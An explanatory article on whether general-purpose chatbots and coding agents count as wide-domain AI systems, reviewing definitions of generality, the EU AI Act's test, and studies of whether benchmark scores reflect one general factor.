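# Are general-purpose chatbots and coding agents wide-domain AI systems? The evidence from tests on unfamiliar tasks

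## What would make an AI system wide-domain rather than narrow?

AI systems differ in how many kinds of task they can do. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, chooses moves in the board game Go. It cannot translate a letter, and it cannot play draughts unless engineers train a new version. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in 2022, will attempt to translate a letter, explain a tax form, write a short program or play draughts.

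AlphaGo is a narrow system, meaning one that is competent at a single task or a small family of related tasks. A wide-domain system is competent at many dissimilar tasks without anyone rebuilding it for each. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude will answer nearly any request, and agents built on the same models can write and run code, but neither ability is enough to show that a system is wide-domain, because the results may not be competent. Developers may also have trained these systems on the kinds of task they do well, in which case their range might amount to a large collection of narrow skills that help little with other tasks.

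### From language model to coding agent

A chatbot begins as a language model, a neural network that developers train to predict the next fragment of text across a huge collection of documents. The collection includes recipes, court judgments, physics lectures and source code, so predicting it well requires some understanding of all of them. After this training, the network only continues whatever text it receives, which makes it awkward to use. Developers therefore train it further on sample requests with good replies, and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure adjusts it to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The scores can come from people or from automatic checks, such as running a program that the model has written to see whether it works. The result is a general assistant, which is a chatbot that runs on a large language model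 and that its developer offers for any request.

Engineers turn the same model into a coding agent by adding a harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control software that let a model act. The harness sends the model a request and a description of the tools. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and sends back the result, such as an error message, and the model writes the next command. This repeats until the model reports that the task is finished or the harness stops it. The agent's environment is the setting in which it works, with its own rules, tools and observations.

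A coding agent's test score therefore reflects both the model and the harness. If an agent does well at an unfamiliar video game because an engineer wrote a harness that turns the screen into a map, part of that success is due to the engineer. If it does badly because the harness discards everything older than ten moves, the same model might succeed with a harness that keeps better notes. A comparison of two models has to use the same harness for both, but a test of what a product can do has to use the whole agent, in the harness that customers get. Neither test answers the other's question, and an agent can be wide-domain in one harness and fail at most unfamiliar tasks in another.

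### Counting kinds of task

Researchers use the word "generality" for at least three properties: breadth (how many kinds of task a system can do), evenness (how steady its performance is across them) and the ability to learn new kinds of task. These tend to occur together in people, which is perhaps why one word is used for all three, but a machine can have some of them without the others.

*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, argues that ChatGPT and its contemporaries had already achieved the most important parts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that usually means an AI system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. The argument is based on the breadth of language models, which discuss many topics, carry out many tasks, work in several languages and pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt.

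In *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) agreed that range matters but argued that it counts for little without performance. In their view, a model that writes code or does mathematics, but not reliably, has a generality that is not yet "sufficiently performant". They proposed a grid with rows for performance and columns for generality.

| Level | Performance needed | Narrow examples | General examples |
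|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2 Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3 Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None |
| 4 Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5 Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None |

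The percentiles above the Emerging level refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared with that of fluent writers. To earn a level in the general column, a system must reach it on most cognitive tasks, including metacognitive tasks such as learning a new skill. Chatbots of September 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, which puts them at the bottom of the general column.

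Morris and colleagues' grid rates the chatbots as whole systems "Emerging AGI". It also lists language models as "Competent" narrow AI, but only for a subset of tasks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) misreports this, saying that Morris and colleagues put current systems at "Competent" narrow AI. The ratings also describe products that are now three years old.

The grid has two weaknesses. It has only two columns, although Morris and colleagues define generality in their text as a range of tasks, which is a matter of degree. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, instead set out graded levels of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, counts five levels in theirs, which rise with the breadth of tasks that an agent has mastered. The more serious weakness is that nobody had a standard set of tasks for filling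 in the cells, so Morris and colleagues called their own placements approximate. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the grid, still finds that existing tests miss part of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with human performance.

### Two systems with the same average

Averaging a system's scores over many tasks hides how much they vary from one kind of task to another. In an example with invented scores, two systems, Even and Uneven, attempt a hundred tasks in each of ten families. The table gives the percentage that each gets right.

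| Task family | Even | Uneven |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 58 | 100 |
| Summaries | 62 | 100 |
| Short programs | 60 | 100 |
| Algebra | 61 | 98 |
| Reading charts | 59 | 97 |
| Contract drafts | 60 | 95 |
| Bookkeeping | 63 | 5 |
| Trip planning | 57 | 3 |
| Unfamiliar board games | 60 | 2 |
| Repairing old software | 60 | 0 |
| **Average** | **60** | **60** |

The standard deviation, a measure of how spread out scores are around their average, is under 2 points for Even and about 47 for Uneven. Which system is broader depends on the score required to count as competent. At 50%, Even covers ten families and Uneven covers six. At 80%, Uneven still covers six, but Even covers none. The choice of families matters too. If bookkeeping were split into invoices, payroll and tax returns, Uneven's average would drop even though the system had not changed.

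The difficulty of the tasks also matters. If Uneven fails at the four hardest families, it looks like a capable system that has reached its limit, but if it fails at the four easiest, it looks like a specialist with unexpected gaps in its abilities. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) credit Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2021) with a way to tell these cases apart by separating capability (how much a system can do) from generality (how that ability is distributed over difficulty).

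The method starts from a curve. Put the difficulty h of tasks on the horizontal axis and the system's success rate ψ(h), between 0 and 1, on the vertical axis. Then:

- Capability Ψ is the area under the curve, ∫ψ(h)dh.
- H is the average difficulty of the tasks that the system solves, ∫hψ(h)dh divided by Ψ.
- Spread is S = √(Ψ × (2H − Ψ)), and generality is 1/S.

The formula is based on the idea that a perfectly general system solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it. Its curve is a step that ends at Ψ, and the average difficulty of the tasks it solves is half of Ψ, so 2H − Ψ is zero. The spread is then zero and generality has no upper limit. When a system solves harder tasks but fails some easier ones, H rises and generality falls.

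In this example, difficulty runs from 0 to 10 and we round each of Uneven's scores to 0% or 100%. If Uneven solves everything up to difficulty 6, its capability is 6, its H is 3 and its spread is 0. If it solves only tasks between difficulties 4 and 10, its capability is still 6, but its H is 7 and its spread is √48, or about 6.9. Even, which succeeds 60% of the time at every difficulty, also has a capability of 6, with an H of 5 and a spread of √24, or about 4.9. On a normalised scale from −1 to 1, these three profiles score 1, −1 and 0 respectively. Even therefore ranks between the two Uneven profiles, although it looked like the ideal generalist in the table. This is because it fails easy tasks as often as hard ones, and nobody can predict which tasks it will fail.

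This also happens in real experiments. In the 2021 experiments, programs that looked for arithmetic progressions in letter-series puzzles solved some hard series but missed easier ones with a different pattern. The programs were highly capable, but most of the human test-takers were more general.

The weak point is the horizontal axis, which measures difficulty. A maze can be rated by its size and a memory test by the number of things to remember, but no agreed scale covers both drafting a contract and playing a board game. One can rate a task's difficulty by how many other systems fail at it, but then the result depends on which systems were used.

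Dhar and colleagues extend this idea by proposing that evaluators ask how broadly and reliably a model performs instead of how intelligent it is. They argue that asking about intelligence also assumes that some fixed set of tasks represents it and that a single hidden trait produces success on those tasks. Whether one broad ability, a general factor, accounts for much of the variation in benchmark scores is a separate statistical question about a whole population of systems. In their illustration, three engineers build robots for handball, badminton and polo. One trains for the whole range of sports, one focuses on handball and badminton and builds a robot that fails at polo, and one looks for an "athletic intelligence" that no finite description can capture. They also show that models rank differently on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles meant to test intelligence, and on LMArena, where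 people vote for the answers they prefer. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because votes may reward tone or length as well as competence.

Their mathematics also needs care. They first define generality as average performance over a distribution of tasks, then show that an average cannot distinguish systems like the ones above, and finally define it as 1 divided by spread. But their formula for spread measures how far successes scatter around their own mean difficulty, so a system that solves only the hardest tenth of tasks gets the same value as one that solves only the easiest tenth. The 2021 formula does not have this defect. The advice to report breadth and reliability together, over a sample of tasks that somebody can defend as representative, still holds, though finding such a sample is most of the work.

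### Skill, and the ability to acquire it

All of the measures so far ignore how a system acquired its skills. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) considered this a basic mistake. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a given task, but its score then reveals little about how it would handle a task they had not prepared for. Chollet instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. This means how much it learns to do over a range of tasks, given what it already knew, how much experience it received, and how different the new tasks are from the old ones.

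Chess shows why the distinction is easy to miss. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using abilities that are useful for other things too. We can therefore infer general ability from a person's skill at chess. But a chess program may have got its skill from its programmers' work or from millions of practice games, and neither means that it can play draughts.

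Chollet argued that adding more benchmarks, each a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, does not solve this problem if developers know the tasks in advance, because they can prepare for fifty benchmarks as they did for one. His example was ANALOGY, a program from the 1960s that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Its programmer had worked out the abstract form of the puzzles himself and written the solution into the code.

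For this reason he distinguished situations new to the system from situations new to both the system and its developers. Only the latter test what the system itself contributes. The terms "held-out task" and "contamination" reflect the same idea. A held-out task is a test task that evaluators keep out of a system's training data and away from its developers. Contamination is the exposure of a system to test tasks or their answers, whether in training or during the test, as when an agent with web access finds the answer key. More subtly, an engineer who writes a harness for a particular test builds knowledge of the tasks' form into the system, even if the tasks themselves stay secret.

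How much weight to give a system's ability to learn depends on what the person judging it needs to know. A user with an ordinary request need not care whether the system's competence came from ten examples or ten million, but the difference matters a good deal to someone predicting how it will do on work that did not exist when it was trained. The definition of a wide-domain system falls between these two positions because it asks for competence without rebuilding. A system can meet that definition even if it needs more examples than a person to learn. But if developers have to run a new round of training for every new kind of task, the range belongs more to them than to the system.

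### The European Union's legal test

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide a "general-purpose AI model", which Article 3(63) defines as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of different tasks. The Act does not specify how many tasks count as a wide range or how well a model must do them.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic steps of computer arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on a large amount of data takes roughly that much computation. The Commission concedes that computation is an imperfect proxy for generality, but chose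 it because providers can estimate it fairly easily. It leaves open the possibility of using benchmarks in the future.

The guidelines describe several hypothetical models that are narrow even though they were trained with 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold. One transcribes speech, one reads text aloud, and others sharpen images, fill in damaged pictures, or write music from prompts and lyrics. Each meets the rule of thumb but does not count as general-purpose, because it does only a small set of tasks competently. Models for chess or weather fail even the rule of thumb if they generate no language, images or video from text. A model below the threshold can also count as general-purpose if it does in fact perform a wide range of tasks. Classification therefore depends on the range of tasks a model does competently, and training computation creates only a presumption. The European Commission's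 *General FAQ* adds that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

The test also applies to models, but most people use a model inside a product. The European Commission explains on its help pages for the Act that an AI agent will typically contain at least one general-purpose model and will itself count as an AI system, the Act's term for the product that contains the model. A general-purpose model can therefore be part of an agent whose harness lets it do only one job.

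### Are people general?

All these definitions use humans as either the source of the tasks or the standard of performance. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, reject that starting point in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that evolution fitted people to the tasks that mattered for survival, and that people seem general to themselves only because they cannot see what they are unable to do. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but ordinary computers play far better, so on this view he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

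Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general with universal intelligence. They said a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has enough of these. Because their memory and attention are finite, people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Goldfeder and colleagues are probably right that humans can do only a sliver of all possible tasks, but this matters less than they suggest. We can compare the breadth of two systems even if neither is universal, just as we can compare the vocabularies of two people who each know a small fraction of the world's words. Carlsen loses to the chess engine, but he can also cook, drive and learn Portuguese, which the engine can't. In 2019, Chollet had already tied "generality" to the range of human tasks and set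 universality aside as an unreasonable goal. Goldfeder and colleagues propose instead a system that can adapt to outdo people at any human task and can also take on useful tasks beyond human reach, which is still a claim about range. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills, and they leave open what counts as useful.

They also make a separate engineering argument that, with limited resources, a specialist will beat a generalist at the specialist's task, and they cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. That may well be true, but a system can be worse than specialists at their own tasks and still have a wider domain. A general practitioner treats a wider range of conditions than a cardiologist or a dermatologist, despite being worse than either in their specialty.

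### Three grades of novelty

Only tasks that are new to a system can show whether its competence extends beyond what its developers prepared it for. Tasks can be new to different degrees, so it helps to separate three grades of novelty.

A **new item in a familiar environment** is a fresh example of a known kind of task, such as a bug that a coding agent has never seen, in a language and type of project that were common in its training data. Chollet calls success on such items local generalisation, or robustness. He counted results as local even when researchers tested game-playing programs on unseen levels of the game the programs had trained on.

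A **new environment** changes the rules, tools or observations while the broad kind of work stays the same. For example, the coding agent might have to use a programming language that a company invented for its own use, or a game-playing agent might have to play a game that the agent's developers did not know. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games with unstated rules, is meant to test this grade. Chollet's closest category is broad generalisation, which he illustrated with a robot that can make coffee in any kitchen.

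A **new domain** involves a different kind of work, as when a coding agent trained on software has to reconcile a set of accounts or plan a chemistry experiment. The skills that carry over are abstract, such as breaking a problem into parts, checking results and noticing mistakes. Chollet called this kind of transfer extreme generalisation, and in 2019 he knew of no example outside living things.

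How new a task is depends on the system's training as much as on the task. An accounting exercise is a new domain for an agent trained only on software, but only a new item for one whose developers trained it on ten thousand accounting exercises. Novelty is hard to judge for general assistants because their training text covers some part of nearly every human field, and outsiders can seldom inspect that text or the tasks developers later used for reinforcement learning. An evaluator who invents a game can be fairly confident that the environment is new to the system, but nobody outside the company can be as confident that a whole domain is new.

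## Do scores on many benchmarks show one broad ability or many separate ones?

A language model that does well on a mathematics benchmark usually does well on benchmarks of science, general knowledge and programming too. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed the same pattern in people's scores on mental tests, and he proposed that a single quantity, g or general intelligence, explained it. Researchers now apply his methods to AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests.

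This matters for deciding whether a system is wide-domain, because nobody can test it on every kind of task. If one broad ability produces the scores, good results on tested tasks are a reason to expect good results on untested ones, but that reason is much weaker if the scores rise together for some other cause.

### Finding what the scores have in common

The correlation between two sets of scores is a number from −1 to 1. It is 1 when the scores rise together in an exact straight-line relationship, 0 when they have no linear relationship, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises.

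Suppose we plot fifty models as dots, with their scores on a mathematics benchmark on the horizontal axis and their scores on a law benchmark on the vertical axis, after rescaling both sets of scores to have the same average and spread. If the scores are strongly correlated, the dots form a long, thin cloud along the diagonal. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the long axis of the cloud, called the first principal component, and then further axes at right angles to it, in decreasing order of how much the dots vary along them. A model's position on the long axis summarizes both of its scores in one number, and this summary loses less information when the cloud is thinner.

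A component's eigenvalue is the variance along its axis, a measure of variation equal to the square of the standard deviation. For two rescaled benchmarks with a correlation of r, the eigenvalues are 1 + r and 1 − r. If r is 0.8, they are 1.8 and 0.2. The eigenvalues always add up to the number of benchmarks, so the first component accounts for 1.8 out of 2, or 90% of the variance. If r is 0, each component accounts for half. The method is the same for five benchmarks, though the cloud then has five dimensions and can't be drawn.

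Researchers call a component a general factor when it is much larger than the rest and every benchmark has a positive weight in it. Strictly, the term belongs to factor analysis, a related method that separates what the benchmarks share from what is specific to each one, such as confusing instructions or wrong answer keys.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Most models lacked scores on many of the benchmarks, so his main analysis uses the 19 models with scores on all five of the following: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (primary-school arithmetic problems), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programs) and GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science).

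| Component | Eigenvalue | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.50 | 90.0% |
| 2 | 0.35 | 6.6% |
| 3 | 0.10 | 1.9% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.9% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.6% |

One can turn this list into an effective number of dimensions by adding up the eigenvalues, squaring the total, and dividing by the sum of their squares. Five equal eigenvalues of 1 give 25 ÷ 5 = 5 dimensions. A single eigenvalue of 5 with four zeros gives 25 ÷ 25 = 1. The eigenvalues in the table give 25.30 ÷ 20.39, or about 1.24. (Krakauer's own figure is 1.23. The published eigenvalues add up to 5.03 and not quite to 5, which explains the difference.)

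The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, between 0.44 and 0.46, so a model's position on it is nearly the same as its average score. On a scale where Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest of the 19 models, is at 0 and OpenAI's o1-preview is at 100, GPT-4 is at 58 and GPT-4o is at 86. In people, the first component of a set of mental tests typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance, a smaller share than in language models.

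But a general factor is a pattern in the differences between systems, not evidence that any of them is competent. If three systems scored 30, 60 and 90 on translation and 3, 6 and 9 on bookkeeping, the correlation would be exactly 1 and one component would account for all of the variance, even though none of the three could keep books.

### Larger and more varied samples

Nineteen models and five benchmarks make a small sample, but other studies have used much larger ones. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on 10 widely used benchmarks. Every benchmark correlated with that factor at more than 0.76. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed 4,395 openly available models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench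 Hard, a collection of puzzles on topics such as logic, dates, sarcasm and shapes. The largest factor accounted for 72% of the variance the subtasks shared.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, got a lower figure in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, where the first component accounts for only about half the variance. Its benchmarks are more varied than Krakauer's and include video questions, computer-aided design, the factory-building game Factorio and office work in a simulated company. Many scores were missing, and Epoch estimated each one from the models that looked most similar, which may also have changed the result.

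| Analysis | Models | Tasks | Share for the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 subtasks of one benchmark | 72% (of shared variance only) |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About 50% |

These shares come from different methods, so small differences between them mean little. Still, all four analyses find one dominant factor, and its share is lowest where the tasks are most varied.

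Even if one factor dominates, models may also have separate abilities in areas such as mathematics and coding. If they do, Kearns points out, scores on two mathematics benchmarks should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a history quiz. Epoch AI made a comparison of this kind by sorting benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and calculating rank correlations, which compare the order of the models and ignore the sizes of the gaps between them. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, 0.68 for pairs in different categories and 0.73 overall. (A methods paragraph in the same publication swaps the first two figures, but only this order fits its conclusion that correlations across categories are "nearly as high" as those within them.) So a model's rank on a coding benchmark predicts its rank on a mathematics benchmark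 almost as well as its rank on another mathematics benchmark does. Some of these correlations are based on only a few models, since Epoch required just five in common for each pair.

Epoch uses this regularity to put all models on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations, so they could not simply average them. Instead they gave each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and looked for the values that best fit this equation:

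score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. By their estimates, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.1 and a slope of 4, the equation predicts scores of 12% for GPT-4 and 90% for GPT-5.

Ho and colleagues assumed for simplicity that a single number could fully describe a model, though they say it cannot. The assumption works rather well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions account for an average of 81% of the variation. But the exceptions follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Google's Gemini models did better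 than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

### Why scores can rise together without a common ability

Release date could explain why models that score higher on one benchmark also score higher on others, since developers build each new model to beat the last one on everything. Similarly, in a group of children aged four to sixteen, the taller ones know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age.

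To check for this, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. Release date accounted for 47% (GSM8K) to 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in scores. After this adjustment, all ten pairs of benchmarks were still positively correlated, and the first component accounted for 77% of the variance, down from 90%. A model that is better at science than is typical for its release date therefore tends to be better at programming too.

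However, models released in the same month can differ greatly in size, and larger models tend to do better at most tasks. Kearns suspected that the general factors in earlier studies largely reflected size. In his own analysis, the number of parameters accounted for 47% of the variation in the dominant factor. He then built a "structured capabilities model", in which size influences several hidden capabilities and these determine the scores through an S-shaped curve. In this model, three factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

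Kearns credits this partly to the inclusion of size, but his results suggest that the S-shaped curve is responsible. When he used the curve and left size out, he got almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%). In a simpler and more informative check in his thesis, he predicted each subtask's scores from model size alone and then correlated the errors. The average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, out of a possible 19. Size therefore explains some of the common factor, but not most of it.

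Shared training data could also cause the correlations. Developers train most language models on overlapping collections of web text. A larger model, or one that trains for longer, learns more from that text and improves on every subject it covers. Scores on those subjects would then be highly correlated, but the correlations would be weak evidence about subjects that the text leaves out.

Benchmarks also overlap in the skills they require. Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that such overlap is enough to produce a general factor. Suppose two tests each draw on 50 small, unrelated skills of equal importance and share 25 of them. Their scores will have a correlation of 0.5, even though no general ability exists. Nearly every text benchmark requires a model to read a question, follow instructions and write an answer, so some overlap is certain.

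Finally, as Chollet pointed out, developers can prepare for many known benchmarks at once. If a company pays for better law data and better chemistry data in the same year, its law and chemistry scores will rise together even if neither dataset helps with the other subject.

### The deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI simplifies these possibilities into two hypothetical worlds in which benchmark scores would look about the same. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability, which improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities that each take separate work to improve, and developers improve them all because customers want them all.

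AlphaGo's skill at Go was no use for anything else, which fits the contingent explanation. But a few years later, models trained only to predict the next word of web text began to beat specialised programs at a range of language tasks, which fits the deep explanation better.

Epoch's evidence about today's models comes from its second principal component, which is much smaller than the first and of borderline statistical significance. It gives positive weights to benchmarks of computer use, office work and playing Factorio, and negative weights to two benchmarks of visual understanding and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The five models that scored highest on this component, which Epoch named "Claudiness", were all versions of Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5.

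Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models got better at agentic work without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch counts this as slight evidence for the contingent world. It sees stronger evidence in developers' spending on specialised training tasks for particular industries, but this is not decisive either, since reinforcement learning on those tasks might also improve a model at others. Experiments that train a model on one kind of task and test it on another can show directly whether it does.

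In the deep world, a model with high scores should handle work that no developer thought of, but it may fail in the contingent world, where "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for". A company could still build a very broad system in the contingent world by adding one kind of task after another, for as long as it had the money, data and computing power.

Epoch proposes finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether its scores follow the general dimension. If they do, that would support the deep explanation. This test is difficult because outsiders seldom know which tasks are unusual for a model. Also, benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract more attention than others, so the unusual benchmarks that people hear about are not a fair sample.

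Haznitrama and colleagues came close to running this test, though for another purpose. They adapted three tests that psychologists give to people: filling in the missing cell of a grid of patterns, searching boxes for hidden tokens without needlessly reopening any, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the combined score on these tests had a correlation of 0.86 with the average score on 11 ordinary benchmarks, as the deep explanation would predict.

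The exception was the pattern grids in picture form, where scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with the ordinary benchmarks. With ten models, the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this is only a hint. A result from the box search makes it more believable. In one version of that test, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw the boxes only as pictures, and 0.99 when the experimenters added a written description containing no new information. GPT-5 could evidently do the search but had trouble using the pictures, and a general factor calculated from mostly written benchmarks would not reveal that weakness. These tests don't quite meet Epoch's conditions, since all three are decades old and the pictures of pattern grids came from a public dataset.

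### Has the common factor weakened?

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer claims that models are becoming less alike in their strengths, which is the "fall" in the title. He divided the models into four periods and analyzed each period separately using four benchmarks, leaving out GPQA Diamond.

| Period | Models | Share for the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
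| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

In his account, every company used the same method in the second period, larger networks and more data, so models improved at everything together. Companies then began to specialise, and from September 2024 they released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and are especially good at hard mathematics and science.

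The account is plausible, but the 64% hardly supports it. With only four models, unrelated scores often correlate by chance. By a rough calculation, four models with random scores on four unrelated benchmarks would produce a first component that explains about 60% of the variance on average. Krakauer himself says that the last group is too small for a statistical test. Ceilings may also have weakened the correlations, because when every new model gets nearly all of a benchmark's questions right, the remaining differences are mostly noise.

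The evidence for the earlier drop is somewhat stronger. With all five benchmarks included, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third. Models within a period are close in age, so release date cannot explain much of the difference. But each period has only seven models, so one or two unusual ones can shift the result.

Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores. The ten correlations between the remainders averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. He interprets this as a sign that models gain one skill at the expense of another, but the subtraction would produce about this average whatever the models were like. The first component is nearly a plain average of the five scores, so each model's remainders must add up to about zero. Five quantities with similar spreads that add up to zero have an average correlation of about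 −1/4.

His test for a second factor has the opposite problem. It found none, but a second eigenvalue had to exceed 1.48 to count, and the first eigenvalue of 4.50 left only about 0.5 for all the others together. The five benchmarks therefore can't show whether smaller, separate abilities exist besides the large common factor.

### From old scores to new tasks

A more practical question than what causes the common factor is how well existing scores predict other results. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with time horizons, a measure from the research organisation METR of how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete at a given success rate. The estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale). Among the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same comparison, the median was 62%. An average over many benchmarks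 therefore predicts time horizons better than a typical single benchmark does, although release date inflates both percentages because newer models have higher scores and longer horizons.

Kearns gave his structured capabilities model a harder test. He left out one of the 19 subtasks and estimated each language model's capabilities from the other 18. He then used the 80% of models with the lowest scores on the omitted subtask to estimate how much each capability mattered for that subtask, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. He repeated this for every subtask and compared the errors with those of two alternatives, one using principal components and the other using only model size.

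Kearns's model had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for size alone. The scores were on a stretched scale, so these are not percentage points. Capabilities estimated from other tasks evidently predict scores much better than size alone does. The model's advantage over principal components is less certain. It did better on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single subtask.

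The errors also varied widely between subtasks. The error was 0.08 for questions about a table of penguins and 4.84 for "web of lies", a puzzle about who is telling the truth. So even within one collection of puzzles, only some tasks' scores can be predicted well from scores on the others. None of the subtasks was completely new to the method, which needs weaker models' scores on the hidden subtask before it can predict stronger models' scores.

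### Rating what a task demands

The results of all these methods depend on which models and benchmarks are in the sample. Adding fifty new models changes the factors and every model's position on them. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this by rating the tasks themselves. *Nature* published their method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

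The method begins with 18 scales, each running from 0 (the task does not need this) to 5 or more. Eleven measure mental demands such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other people's minds. Five measure knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences. The last two measure how unusual the task is and how long it would take a competent person. A guide defines every level of every scale and gives three examples. In one well-known puzzle, Anne moves a marble while Sally is away, and the solver must say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might rate a 4 for understanding minds and a 0 for reasoning about quantities.

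This is, in effect, an attempt at the common scale of difficulty that measures of generality have lacked. Researchers can use it to compare a medical calculation with a logic puzzle on each demand separately, though it doesn't reduce difficulty to one number.

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o, rather than people, apply the guides to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings. To check them, five people rated a sample of the questions and then agreed on a joint rating for each. The correlation between these joint ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86.

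The ratings help explain why benchmark scores rise together. Many benchmarks require abilities that their designers did not mean to measure, so supposedly different tests overlap. The ratings also show that most of the benchmarks require no spatial reasoning or understanding of other minds, so a general factor calculated from them provides little evidence about either ability.

The researchers then build an ability profile for a model by testing it on all the questions. For each scale, they select the questions on which no other scale's demand is higher, and plot the model's success rate against the level of demand. They fit an S-shaped curve to the points and define the model's ability on that scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences, based on about 3,800 suitable questions.

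Unlike an average score, an ability defined this way doesn't depend on the mix of questions. Llama got 62% of those questions right. If someone added hundreds of copies of the hardest ones, its average would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3, because its success rate at each difficulty level would be the same. Its ability also doesn't depend on which other models took the test.

The last step is to predict whether a model will succeed at a task. In a simplified example with four scales, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the task requires a 4 on the second scale, where the model has only a 2. For real predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a small statistical program for each language model. It takes a question's 18 demands, plus a measure of how hard the answer is to guess, and returns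 the probability that the model will answer correctly.

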